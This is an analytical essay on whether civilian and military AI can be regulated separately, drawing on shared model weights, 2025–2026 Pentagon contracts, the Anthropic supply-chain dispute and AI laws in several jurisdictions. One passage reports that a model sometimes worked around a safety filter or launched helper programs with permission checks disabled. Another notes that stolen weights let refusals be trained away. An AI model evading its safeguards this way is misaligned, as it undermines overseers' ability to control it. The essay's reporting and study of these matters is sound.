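A second difference, which the percentages don't show, is that making a kilogram of bomb-grade uranium uses up about 24 kilograms of reactor fuel that utilities could have burned, while copying a model's weights uses up nothing. Once a company has paid for pretraining, it can sell one copy to hospitals and tune another for the Navy, and the Navy's version costs only the additional work. Sharing is therefore far more attractive than it was for uranium, and building a separate military model is correspondingly wasteful.

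### Two products from the same weights

Anthropic's current models show how a company can give users different levels of access to the same model. In September 2026 it released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have identical weights, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Its announcement, quoted in Thurrott's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, called them "the same model, but with different levels of safeguards". Anyone can use Fable, which blocks some requests in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos allows more of them, and Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic limits it to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences.

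Anthropic had released an earlier pair of models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June. Fable 5's system passed risky questions about hacking or biology to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, in collaboration with the U.S. government. Nachez reports in *Same model, different safeguards* that Anthropic describes the restrictions as an overlay that it applies when the model runs, separate from the weights.

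Anthropic vets people and organizations for particular kinds of risky work, whether they are civilian or military. A biology laboratory or an electric utility's security team could qualify for Mythos, and a soldier writing a report could use Fable. Still, a company could use the same method to admit defense users to a separate version, and a regulator could write different rules for each version, much as the FAA licenses some Falcon 9 flights and not others.

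The boundary is easy to move. Fable 5.1 lets all its users look for vulnerabilities in source code, which Anthropic had previously restricted more tightly in this line of models. Claude Security, which scans software for flaws, runs on Mythos 5.1 and is open to all enterprise subscribers. These decisions may be sensible, since defenders need to find flaws before attackers do, but Anthropic made them in one summer without building or rebuilding anything physical.

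The boundary also lasts only while Anthropic controls the weights. Hickey notes that weights fit into fairly small files, which makes a theft or an unannounced transfer hard to detect. Anyone who got them could run the model without the filters and train away the refusals, as users of openly released models can already do.

Some dangers are in the weights themselves, which is a harder problem for any division made above the weights. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 worked around a safety filter or started helper programs with their permission checks turned off in fewer than 0.01 percent of the outputs it monitored. The company also raised its assessment of the risk that a misaligned model, one acting against its developers' intentions, could cause a catastrophe from very low to low. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

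Safety rules against misuse are much easier to confine to civilians than rules about how the model itself behaves. If a law required developers to keep the public from getting help with biological weapons, Anthropic could comply by tightening Fable's filters, and a defense user of Mythos would notice no difference. If the law instead barred the release of any model that sometimes evades its operators' controls, Anthropic might have to train the shared weights further, which would delay both products. A faulty valve in the Falcon 9 likewise delays both civilian and military launches.

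### Are civilian and military AI inseparable?

In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a working paper on why competitors fail to restrain themselves, Dasdan (2025) calls AI research and development "completely inseparable" between civilian and military applications. He argues that a government cannot restrict one and permit the other because both use the same models, training techniques and hardware. He considers nuclear technology more separable because power stations use uranium of low enrichment, while weapons need higher enrichment.

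Dasdan asserts this about AI without testing it against particular military systems, and several don't fit. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find vehicles, buildings and other objects in drone video. Its early targeting software relied on image-recognition models trained on military footage that people had labeled for the purpose, so a licensing requirement for frontier models would not have covered it.

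But this example is becoming weaker. Hickey mentions two products, Scale AI's Donovan and Palantir's AIP, that the companies were testing for battlefield assessment and planning. Both connect general language models to a military user's own data. An officer might use a specialized model to find a tank in a photograph and a general one to summarize the reports about it. A delay to the general model would hinder part of the officer's work.

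Drone autonomy is a different kind of counterexample. Hickey writes that drones use different models from those of the frontier companies. A drone mostly has to navigate, it can carry only a small computer, and it can't wait for an answer from a distant data center. A strict license for frontier models could therefore fail to cover an important part of military AI. But commercial drones have the same constraints, and a program that follows a cyclist for a film crew has a good deal in common with one that follows a truck for an attacker, so drones don't show that civilian and military AI are separable.

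Dasdan uses the war in Ukraine to show that competition overwhelms restraint, since both sides went from dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years. The increase is good evidence that countries at war won't hold back a useful weapon. But it is of little help in judging whether they could regulate frontier models separately, because the drones did not depend on those models.

Classified training data separates the sectors in one direction. Models can sometimes reproduce parts of their training data, so an agency that trains a model on secret material has to guard the resulting weights as it would guard the documents, and cannot let the developer put them back into a public product. The government can keep adopting commercial improvements, but companies cannot use the improvements that come from secret data in their public products. The sums involved are significant. In 2024 the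 National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite images, announced plans to spend about $700 million on labeling data for AI.

Separate hosting protects secrets without creating a different model. In 2024 Microsoft installed OpenAI's GPT-4 for American intelligence agencies on a network with no connection to the internet. Microsoft said the model could read the agencies' files but would not learn from them, so their secrets would not enter the weights. An agency can have its own building, staff and rules for such a copy and still depend completely on commercial pretraining.

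Dasdan's claim is therefore wrong about AI as a whole but nearly right about the pretraining of general models. He partly concedes this when he describes civilian and military AI as identical technologies with "different deployment contexts". A law can regulate deployment contexts, as the 1954 Atomic Energy Act did for reactors that worked in much the same way but had different owners and purposes.

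How much the inseparable part matters depends on what general models contribute to military strength. Hickey suggests thinking in terms of a conversion rate, the percentage by which military capabilities improve when civilian models improve by a given percentage. If the two percentages are nearly equal, the commercial model is the critical asset in an arms race, and any rule that slows it slows the military too. In July 2024 he thought the rate was low, because the models were too unreliable for many military tasks and armed forces would need time to test them and retrain staff. He expected it to rise as those obstacles shrank. Models have improved greatly since then, especially at hacking, so his estimate is probably out of date, though nobody has a good way to measure the current rate.

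### Why rivals would find it hard to agree

If a rule on common weights slows the armed forces of the country that adopts it, the natural remedy is to get its rival to adopt the rule too. Each side then has to check on the other, which makes distinguishability important. Hickey took the concept from *Dual Use Deception* (2023), in which Vaynman and Volpe study why rival states manage to limit some weapons and not others. They point out that almost every technology is dual-use to some degree, so the label explains little by itself.

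They define distinguishability as how easy it is to tell whether a state is pursuing military or civilian activities. It depends on what the technology looks like, whether its military and civilian versions are developed in the same way, how each is deployed, and how quickly one can become the other. Their second property, integration, is how widely and deeply a technology is embedded in the armed forces and the civilian economy. A warship is easy to distinguish from a cargo ship, but ships are highly integrated because navies and merchants use them for many tasks.

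When distinguishability is low, a state could break an agreement without hiding its weapons project, just by calling it civilian, so its rival will want intrusive inspections. High integration makes those inspections dangerous to accept, because an inspector checking one thing can learn about many others, from unrelated weapons to trade secrets. With both problems, each side needs inspections that the other can't safely allow. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone".

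| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Few obstacles to agreement: long-range rockets after 1970, satellites before 1970 | Inspections are risky but often unnecessary: warships, combat aircraft |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Inspections are necessary and tolerable: nuclear technology, long-range rockets before 1970 | Inspections are necessary and intolerable: satellites after 1970, recent drones, cyber weapons |

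They placed 24 technologies in this scheme, some more than once because their properties changed. They considered civilian and military nuclear technology hard to distinguish, since the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. This fits the enrichment figures better than Dasdan's description does. But nuclear technology has few uses, and states mostly keep it apart from everything else. When countries negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, West German officials feared that inspectors would spy on their nuclear industry for the Soviets. They did not worry about their armed forces, since a reactor reveals very little about them. West Germany accepted inspections.

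Civilian and military uses of a technology can become harder to separate over time, as happened with space technology. Early satellites were few and their purposes fairly clear, so the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 could ban nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for inspections of satellites. During the 1970s satellites took on many more military and commercial tasks, and a spacecraft that could repair a satellite could also sabotage one. The United States and the Soviet Union tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons and failed each time. The Soviets wanted the ban to cover the Space Shuttle.

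Military and civilian rockets became easier to tell apart during the Cold War. A proposal to freeze missile numbers failed in 1964, partly because Soviet missiles and space launchers used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s, the Soviets kept their missiles in hardened silos, while their space launchers had grown larger and still flew from well-known open pads. American intelligence could tell them apart, and the United States stopped demanding inspections in the talks that limited long-range missiles. The two kinds of rocket had diverged because engineers optimized them for different jobs, not because either side set out to make verification easier. Something similar could happen in AI if armed forces came to need models that businesses had no use for. So far, the economics of pretraining favor sharing one general model across military and civilian uses.

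Vaynman and Volpe did not include AI among their 24 technologies, because they covered only weapons and the vehicles that carry them. They predict that AI will fall into the dead zone, because the signs of a military purpose would be hidden in software and AI would be part of so many other systems that no state would want a rival examining it. This is a forecast by analogy, and the dead zone in their data contains only five cases, but it matches Hickey's analysis of pretraining. The outlook may be less bleak for weapons that carry AI, where Hickey finds distinguishability high. Vaynman and Volpe also suggest that states might limit behavior instead of capabilities, though a state could then respond to a violation only after the damage was done.

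The theory concerns agreements between rivals, but a government has much more power over its own companies than over a rival state. It can demand records, send inspectors with security clearances and prosecute people who lie to them. Outsiders found it hard to tell military from civilian nuclear technology, yet Congress had no trouble separating the weapons plants from the power stations, because it knew who owned each and whom each was working for. Low distinguishability therefore doesn't prevent a country from separating its own sectors. High integration is the more serious obstacle, because a domestic rule on the common part of a technology affects everyone who builds on it, including the armed forces.

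### Who pays for the common part

The government paid for most of the technology that nuclear power and nuclear weapons shared, including the enrichment plants and the Navy's reactor design. Early computer chips had a similar start. Hickey notes that Fairchild Semiconductor, one of the first companies to make them, got up to 95 percent of its revenue from the military or NASA. In both cases, the civilian product came from work the government had ordered for its own purposes.

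Private companies pay to pretrain frontier AI models and expect to recover the money mainly from businesses and consumers. In the summer of 2025 the Defense Department announced agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. OpenAI's agreement was to last about a year and was worth at most roughly 2 percent of the company's revenue, which it had reported that June to be running at about $10 billion a year. Anthropic's was to last two years, for a maximum of $100 million a year. That was also about 2 percent of revenue, which the company reported that August at a rate of more than $5 billion a year. For Google's parent company, the full $200 million was less than a tenth of 1 percent of its 2024 revenue of $350 billion.

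xAI was an exception. Press reports put its expected revenue for 2025 at around $500 million, so $200 million would have mattered a great deal to it.

All these percentages are uncertain. The $200 million is a ceiling, and actual payments may have been far lower, since the department committed only about $2 million when it signed OpenAI's agreement. But the agreements omit sales to the armed forces through cloud companies and defense contractors, as well as any secret contracts. The revenue figures for OpenAI and Anthropic are annual projections from a short period, when both companies were growing very quickly, and they have grown a great deal since. Neither company was covering its costs in 2025, so investors were paying for much of the pretraining. They expected their returns to come mostly from commercial sales, but some may also have expected governments to become large customers.

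Even if the true military share were several times higher, commercial demand would still pay for most of the pretraining. This supports the objection's fourth premise, that the race-critical asset in AI is the commercial model, at least for military tasks that use general models. For the same reason, copying the 1954 exemption would achieve less for AI than the original did for warheads. An exemption for work done by or for the government would cover the military's own tuning, hosting and weapons, but not the pretraining they depend on, which companies do for their own business. If Congress also exempted pretraining because the armed forces use the resulting models, it would exempt the commercial product too.

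The government could avoid this choice by paying for its own pretraining. Belfield expected the largest training runs to cost billions of dollars soon and then tens of billions, which the United States could afford. But the government would be duplicating what American companies already make and competing with them for chips and researchers.

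## Commercial models on classified military networks, 2025-2026

The American armed forces have so far relied on companies for general-purpose AI instead of paying for their own pretraining. Their dealings with those companies since 2025 provide the best evidence of how much a commercial model can differ from its military version, meaning the same model retuned, safeguarded differently or hosted separately for defense users. Much of this evidence is public only because one supplier sued the government and a news organization sued for the contracts.

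### The contracts of July 2025

In July 2025, the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents, many heavily redacted. The companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The intended uses included logistics, intelligence and "warfighting".

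The contracts covered collaboration as well as finished software. Under all four, the department could give the companies test datasets for military tasks and brief them on its missions and the threats it faced. In return, the companies would brief officials on how their newest models performed, comment on the department's AI strategy and join it in simulated exercises. Google would also report on how adversaries use AI. The department hoped this exchange would lead to "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. A February 2026 amendment let OpenAI place engineers with military units, including the combatant commands that run operations.

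Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge research fellow who studies military AI, told The Intercept that the companies were far more closely integrated into the department's work than people had understood. Contractors did the work at Hanford too, but General Electric's staff there made plutonium for a single customer, while OpenAI's engineers adapt a product that the company also sells to everybody else. Some of the military briefings were meant to inform the "development / release of technologies", so the armed forces' needs could influence the general product, though nobody has shown publicly that they did.

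### How Claude Gov differed from Claude

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. In March 2025 the Defense Department began using Claude Gov, a line of models for national security work. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest public description, and Anthropic and the government mostly did not dispute the facts it sets out.

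| | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov, as the Defense Department used it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Refused some requests from a government health agency | Tailored to government work |
| Monitoring | Detects harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervenes | Records risk scores that Anthropic can't see, and can't intervene |
| Usage policy | Anthropic's ordinary restrictions | Fewer restrictions: allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare |

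Claude Gov still had its own safeguards. thezvi (2026) wrote in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, a commentary based partly on private sources, that the model continued to refuse some requests.

But Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the usage policy, which Lin called "a purely contractual limit". Once a model was installed, Anthropic could not read the department's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. A deployed model also doesn't change by itself, so Anthropic had to train a new model to replace it with a better one. The department and its cloud providers tested each replacement before approving it. The department had its own copy, tests and terms of use, but it still depended on Anthropic for every new version.

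The health agency in the table was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), whose staff were using the commercial model in 2025. The model refused some of their prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. People who study dangerous diseases can need looser safeguards for the same reason that weapons analysts do. In August 2025 Anthropic agreed to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government. The division between Claude Gov and the commercial model therefore separated government users from the public more than soldiers from civilians, much as the nuclear exemption of 1954 did.

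### The dispute over two limits

In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the department discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a new internal portal for AI tools. The department told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person making the decision.

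Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails that the company's training and testing did not show Claude to be safe for either use. He thought Claude was not reliable enough to avoid mistakes in autonomous weapons, which could be grave, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. He accepted that the military makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. The company also objected that giving up these limits would contradict its founding purpose, however reliable Claude was.

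The department held that the law and the country's elected leaders set the limits on military action, and that a supplier should not add its own. In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every AI contract. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, also worried about interference during operations. He said Anthropic's negotiators had told the department in December that it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the company's limits. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation. Lin found it undisputed that Amodei had told the department Anthropic had no objection to that use.

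Some people who distrust the Pentagon share part of its worry. Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief scientist, objects to private companies making decisions about warfare that should belong to the state, including which guardrails constrain its forces.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He said Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but he gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the term. If Anthropic refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, which would let him bar it from defense work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

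Amodei refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Defense Department and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the supply-chain label the same day and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. He signed the formal designation on March 3. The next morning Michael sent Amodei revised contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

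Lin thought it was inconsistent to threaten to compel Anthropic and also decide to exclude it, since the threat implied that the company was essential to national security and the exclusion implied that it was a danger. The threat is also good evidence for the objection's fourth premise, that the commercial model is the asset critical to the AI race. In the Cold War, the government never needed an emergency law to get plutonium from Hanford, because it owned the site.

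### Two lawsuits and two answers

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged his use of each in a separate court on March 9. In California, Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. The statute in her case covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a national security system. By the August ruling, the government had largely abandoned its claim that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models. Lin concluded that the company didn't meet the statute's definition, and that officials had punished it for criticizing them and denied it a fair process. She accepted that the department may choose any supplier it likes.

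The other case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. In April the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reported that the judges weighed the financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the military gets AI "during an active military conflict". On September 25 the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

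Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that this second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers manipulation by "any person". The majority therefore did not need to find that Anthropic was hostile. It also saw no retaliation for speech, because it believed Anthropic's refusal of a contract term had prompted the designation.

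According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority relied on the refusals at a government agency and on evidence that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms. The majority found it reasonable for the department to fear that people could die if a model refused to cooperate mid-operation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought this statute also required malicious intent.

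Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on November 18. On November 20, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. The September ruling is the latest on the merits. For now, Lin's injunction blocks the broader ban, but the department can still exclude Anthropic from its own contracts.

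The appeals court's reasoning also concerns separability. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. The majority considered it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. By this reasoning, the military could keep a copy on its own network, out of the developer's reach, and still be exposed to choices the developer had made in training. This is a legal judgment by a court that deferred to the government on national security, not a technical finding. But it is consistent with the technology, since hosting a model separately does not change its weights.

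### Replacing Claude

OpenAI reached an agreement for classified networks on February 27, the day of Anthropic's deadline. On May 1 the department announced classified-network agreements with seven companies. The Associated Press' *Pentagon inks AI deals with Google, Microsoft, AWS, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX* (2026) lists them as Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX, which now supplies xAI's Grok models. Some of the seven mainly contribute cloud computing or chips. Google, OpenAI and SpaceX brought frontier models that they also sold commercially.

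*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Michael as saying that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved from Anthropic to other suppliers by September 10. The work on Maven, the targeting system that Palantir runs for the military, had moved months earlier, and Michael expected the rest to follow by the end of September. He said that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because any company might fall behind the others. He also said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok faster than both. Michael had led the dispute with Anthropic, so he was not a neutral judge of the replacements.

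The change was quick for such a large organization but not immediate. A March 5 memorandum gave the department's offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. When that period ended on September 1, some of the work still had to be moved. In March, after the ban, U.S. Central Command used Claude in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by The Intercept.

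The military could switch within months because several companies had already trained comparable models at their own expense. If a safety rule delays one company's model, the armed forces can use another, which limits the harm. Having several suppliers would help less under a licensing law, which would apply to every American developer and could delay all their models at once.

The episode also weakens the claim that a country in a race will not accept any loss of capability. During a war, Hegseth gave up a model he had just praised over contract terms that covered two uses. He and Michael judged that control over the technology was worth the disruption. Speed was evidently not their only concern, but they did not give up the model for safety, so the episode doesn't show that they would accept a delay for a safety rule.

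Some models were harder to do without than others. Lin's order cites news reports from April 2026 that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun deploying Mythos, Anthropic's flaw-finding model, while the department was removing Claude elsewhere. Participants in Anthropic's pilot program reported at least 129,000 verified software flaws, by their own count, between April and July, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). Anthropic has not published how serious the flaws were or how many have been fixed. The consulting firm Booz Allen said one of its analysts used Mythos to review eight working systems in 12 days, a job that had previously taken a larger team months.

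Although the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, in December 2026 the company made a newer version, Mythos 5.2, available to vetted public-sector cybersecurity teams on a cloud that Amazon runs for government work. Approved customers can use it there on projects covered by American arms-export rules.

### The disputed clause on refusals

The contract papers also contain the phrase "minimal refusal rates", which OpenAI and the Pentagon deny agreeing to. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a document labeled P00003, an expanded version of OpenAI's 2025 contract. The document lists work on "OpenAI Mission Models", which it defines as national security models with such rates. It doesn't specify which requests the models should stop refusing. The public version of ChatGPT refuses, for example, to rank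 targets for drone strikes.

OpenAI says the department proposed this language in a draft, that OpenAI rejected it, and that the signed contract does not include it. The department says it released the document by mistake and that the phrase appears in no "active" contract with OpenAI.

There is significant circumstantial evidence that the disputed document was the signed version. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the papers it received was labeled a draft. A separate page shows that OpenAI and the government both signed an agreement to the contents of P00003 on February 6. The government's lawyer first confirmed that the disputed document was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation within hours, and said days later that the document was not the final version. The lawyer promised to provide the correct one but gave no date. The February 27 version of the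 contract has a section with the same heading, but the government blacked out all the text below it.

OpenAI itself says the department wanted models that seldom refuse, so that much is well established. Whether OpenAI ever agreed to provide them is unresolved. The department's denial covers only active contracts, so it would be true even if an earlier contract, since replaced, had contained the phrase. OpenAI's denial is broader, as it says it never agreed to such language. The signed text of P00003 would settle the matter.

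On either account, the department was asking OpenAI to change how its models behave for military users, not to supply a separately pretrained model. The dispute with Anthropic was likewise about terms of use and fears of refusals, and both sides assumed that Claude would come from the company's ordinary development work. They could argue over safeguards and terms because a company can vary these, unlike pretraining, from customer to customer.

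In February, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company's Pentagon agreement reflected its bans on domestic mass surveillance and its insistence on human responsibility for the use of force, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026). In July, OpenAI described its contracts as barring use for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or making high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

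These limits closely resemble those that led the department to expel Anthropic. The Intercept explains this by saying that OpenAI's deal, as drafted, ultimately allows whatever the government considers legal. Amodei, who leads OpenAI's rival Anthropic, called the deal's safeguards "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. OpenAI maintains that the restrictions are in the signed agreement. Outsiders can't check who is right, because the government redacted the entire section on oversight of the system.

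### Military versions in everyday use

Most military users access these models through GenAI.mil, which handles sensitive but unclassified work. The department opened it in December 2025 with a government edition of Google's Gemini, for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (2026), citing GeekWire, reports that over 1.3 million people had adopted it by May 2026. That is more than 40% of those eligible, though the figure doesn't measure how often they use it.

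The department added ChatGPT Mil and Grok on August 31, 2026. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, quotes the department's announcement that ChatGPT Mil offers "a familiar commercial experience" in a secure setting. The department was presenting the military version's similarity to the commercial one as an advantage. Users chat with the model, upload files and build simple custom assistants, mostly for planning, logistics and administration.

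One official, who pays for Claude at home, told Vincent that 20 minutes with it could accomplish what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed the way the department had set up GenAI.mil, not the models on it, saying users couldn't connect it to other software, build agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) or give it access to their email. The time comparison is one anonymous person's estimate, and access to these features may vary, since the Navy photographed the GenAI.mil task force teaching sailors to build agents in July. If the official is right, the biggest difference between the military and civilian versions came from the government's networks and rules.

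Those rules also cause delays. In December 2025 officials said that ChatGPT and Grok would soon join Gemini on the portal, but adding them took almost nine months. A civilian safety review that held up a new model for a few months might therefore add little delay for the portal's users if it ran alongside the military's own approval process. If the department started its process only after the civilian review had finished, the two delays would add up. A review could also add more delay on classified systems such as Maven, where the department showed it could put a different company's model into use much sooner.

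## Military exemptions in AI laws and bills

The delay that a civilian safety review would cause the armed forces depends first on whether the review applies to their models. The 1954 nuclear exemption could cover whole plants, because a plant like Hanford worked almost entirely for the government. An AI exemption applies to a product that the armed forces share with everyone else, so it has to specify which part is exempt. Lawmakers have done this differently, and their choice determines whether the exemption covers only the military's copy or the pretrained model too.

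### Europe's exclusion for military purposes

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has the most explicit military exclusion. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems to the extent that people sell or use them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies whether a ministry or a private contractor runs the system, and whether or not anyone modified it first. The EU had limited room to regulate these uses because its treaties leave national security to the member states.

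The word "exclusively" in the EU AI Act's military exemption causes most of the difficulty, because some systems have both military and civilian uses. Recital 24, in the Act's preamble, covers these systems. The preamble is not binding, but courts use it to interpret the articles. A company that sells a system for both purposes must comply with the Act. An army can still buy the system, and military use of it stays outside the Act. If a police force uses a system made only for the army, even temporarily, the police must make sure that it complies.

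Suppose a company sells the same translation system to hospitals and to an army. The army has no duties under the Act when it uses the system on intercepted radio messages, but its order doesn't change the company's duties. By contrast, American enrichment plants needed no license even when they were making fuel for private utilities.

Article 2(3) also mentions only "AI systems", meaning finished products. A separate chapter covers the general-purpose models inside them. If a developer trains a model with more than 10^25 operations (single steps of arithmetic), the law presumes that the model could cause large-scale harm. The developer must normally assess and reduce the risks, secure the model and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, and a developer that counts an army among its customers still has them. It is less clear whether they would apply to a general-purpose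 model supplied only to armed forces, because the exclusion doesn't mention models but the Act also leaves member states' powers over national security untouched.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, has no general exemption for military systems, but its definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the federal government." The definition covers the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The law applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and places heavier duties on those with over $500 million in annual revenue.

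For example, the military might use a model to shut down an enemy's power grid, doing $2 billion in damage. If the operation is lawful, SB 53 doesn't require the developer to plan for it. But the developer must still consider whether the public version could do this on its own, or whether a foreign group could steal the weights and use them to do it. These dangers all come from the same ability in the same weights, so the exclusion hardly reduces the developer's work on the shared model.

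The exclusion also partly restates an existing limit, because the Constitution prevents California from regulating the federal government's own operations. It is therefore weak evidence that state legislators were trying to protect the country's position in a race.

Another clause may matter more. SB 53 does not apply to the extent that it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal agency and a frontier developer. If a Pentagon contract forbade a company to reveal anything about a classified version of a model, the company would not have to publish a report on that version. The clause covers only the conflict itself, but the agency and the company write the contract, so they have some control over how far the state law applies.

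New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The 2026 amendments brought it close to California's law, including the exclusion for lawful federal activity, but New York requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours instead of California's usual 15 days.

### China's rules for public services

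China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer generative AI services to the public in mainland China. They expressly exclude companies, research institutes and other organizations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. The People's Liberation Army needs no separate exemption, since a model on a military network is not offered to the public.

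Services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people need a security assessment, and their providers must file details of their algorithms with the government. Providers are also responsible for the legality of their training data, including pretraining data. The rules therefore affect a shared model once its developer wants to sell it to the public. They do not cover a model kept for the state or for the developer's own use, however capable it is.

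This gap is wider than Europe's. A Chinese company would have no duties under the measures if it trained its strongest model, gave it to the army and postponed a public version indefinitely. Other Chinese laws, such as those on data and state secrets, would still apply. The measures mostly concern what the public sees, so their omission of military models is little evidence of how much safety Beijing would give up to win a race.

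### The voluntary federal review

No federal law requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, 2026, set up a voluntary review. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as treating AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack.

The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, 60 days to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains that the agencies also use the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers of those models can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. MeriTalk reports that the order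 expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance.

The review is voluntary, so it doesn't need a military exemption, and a military agency, the NSA, helps run it. Concern about the race still affected its terms. The White House nearly issued the order in May but withdrew it over fears that it would hinder American innovation and competitiveness, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026). The final version cut the review period from 90 days to 30.

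Ten days after signing the order, the administration showed that it could restrict a commercial model without a safety law. Officials worried that users could get around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and used an export-control directive to make the company cut off foreign nationals. Anthropic could not check users' nationality quickly enough, so on June 12 it suspended both models for everyone. According to Slaughter and May, more than 100 approved American organizations and government agencies regained access to Mythos 5 on June 26, and the government lifted the restrictions four days later, though Mythos remained restricted outside the United States.

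The government's action cut off American users, including some agencies, from two of the country's most capable models for about two weeks. This counts against the view that a country in a race never slows its own leading models. It is imperfect evidence because officials had meant to cut off only foreigners, and denying them technology is also a way of racing.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most developed proposal for binding federal rules is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or HR 9925. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on July 23. Its duties increase with the size of the company:

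- Any company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report when it deploys a new or substantially modified one. It must also report critical safety incidents, such as theft of the weights or loss of control.
- A company with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also register, follow a published safety framework, pay for a yearly audit and report on risks from its internal use of models.
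- Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending, a company must hire a licensed outside organization to judge, at least every six months, whether its precautions are adequate.

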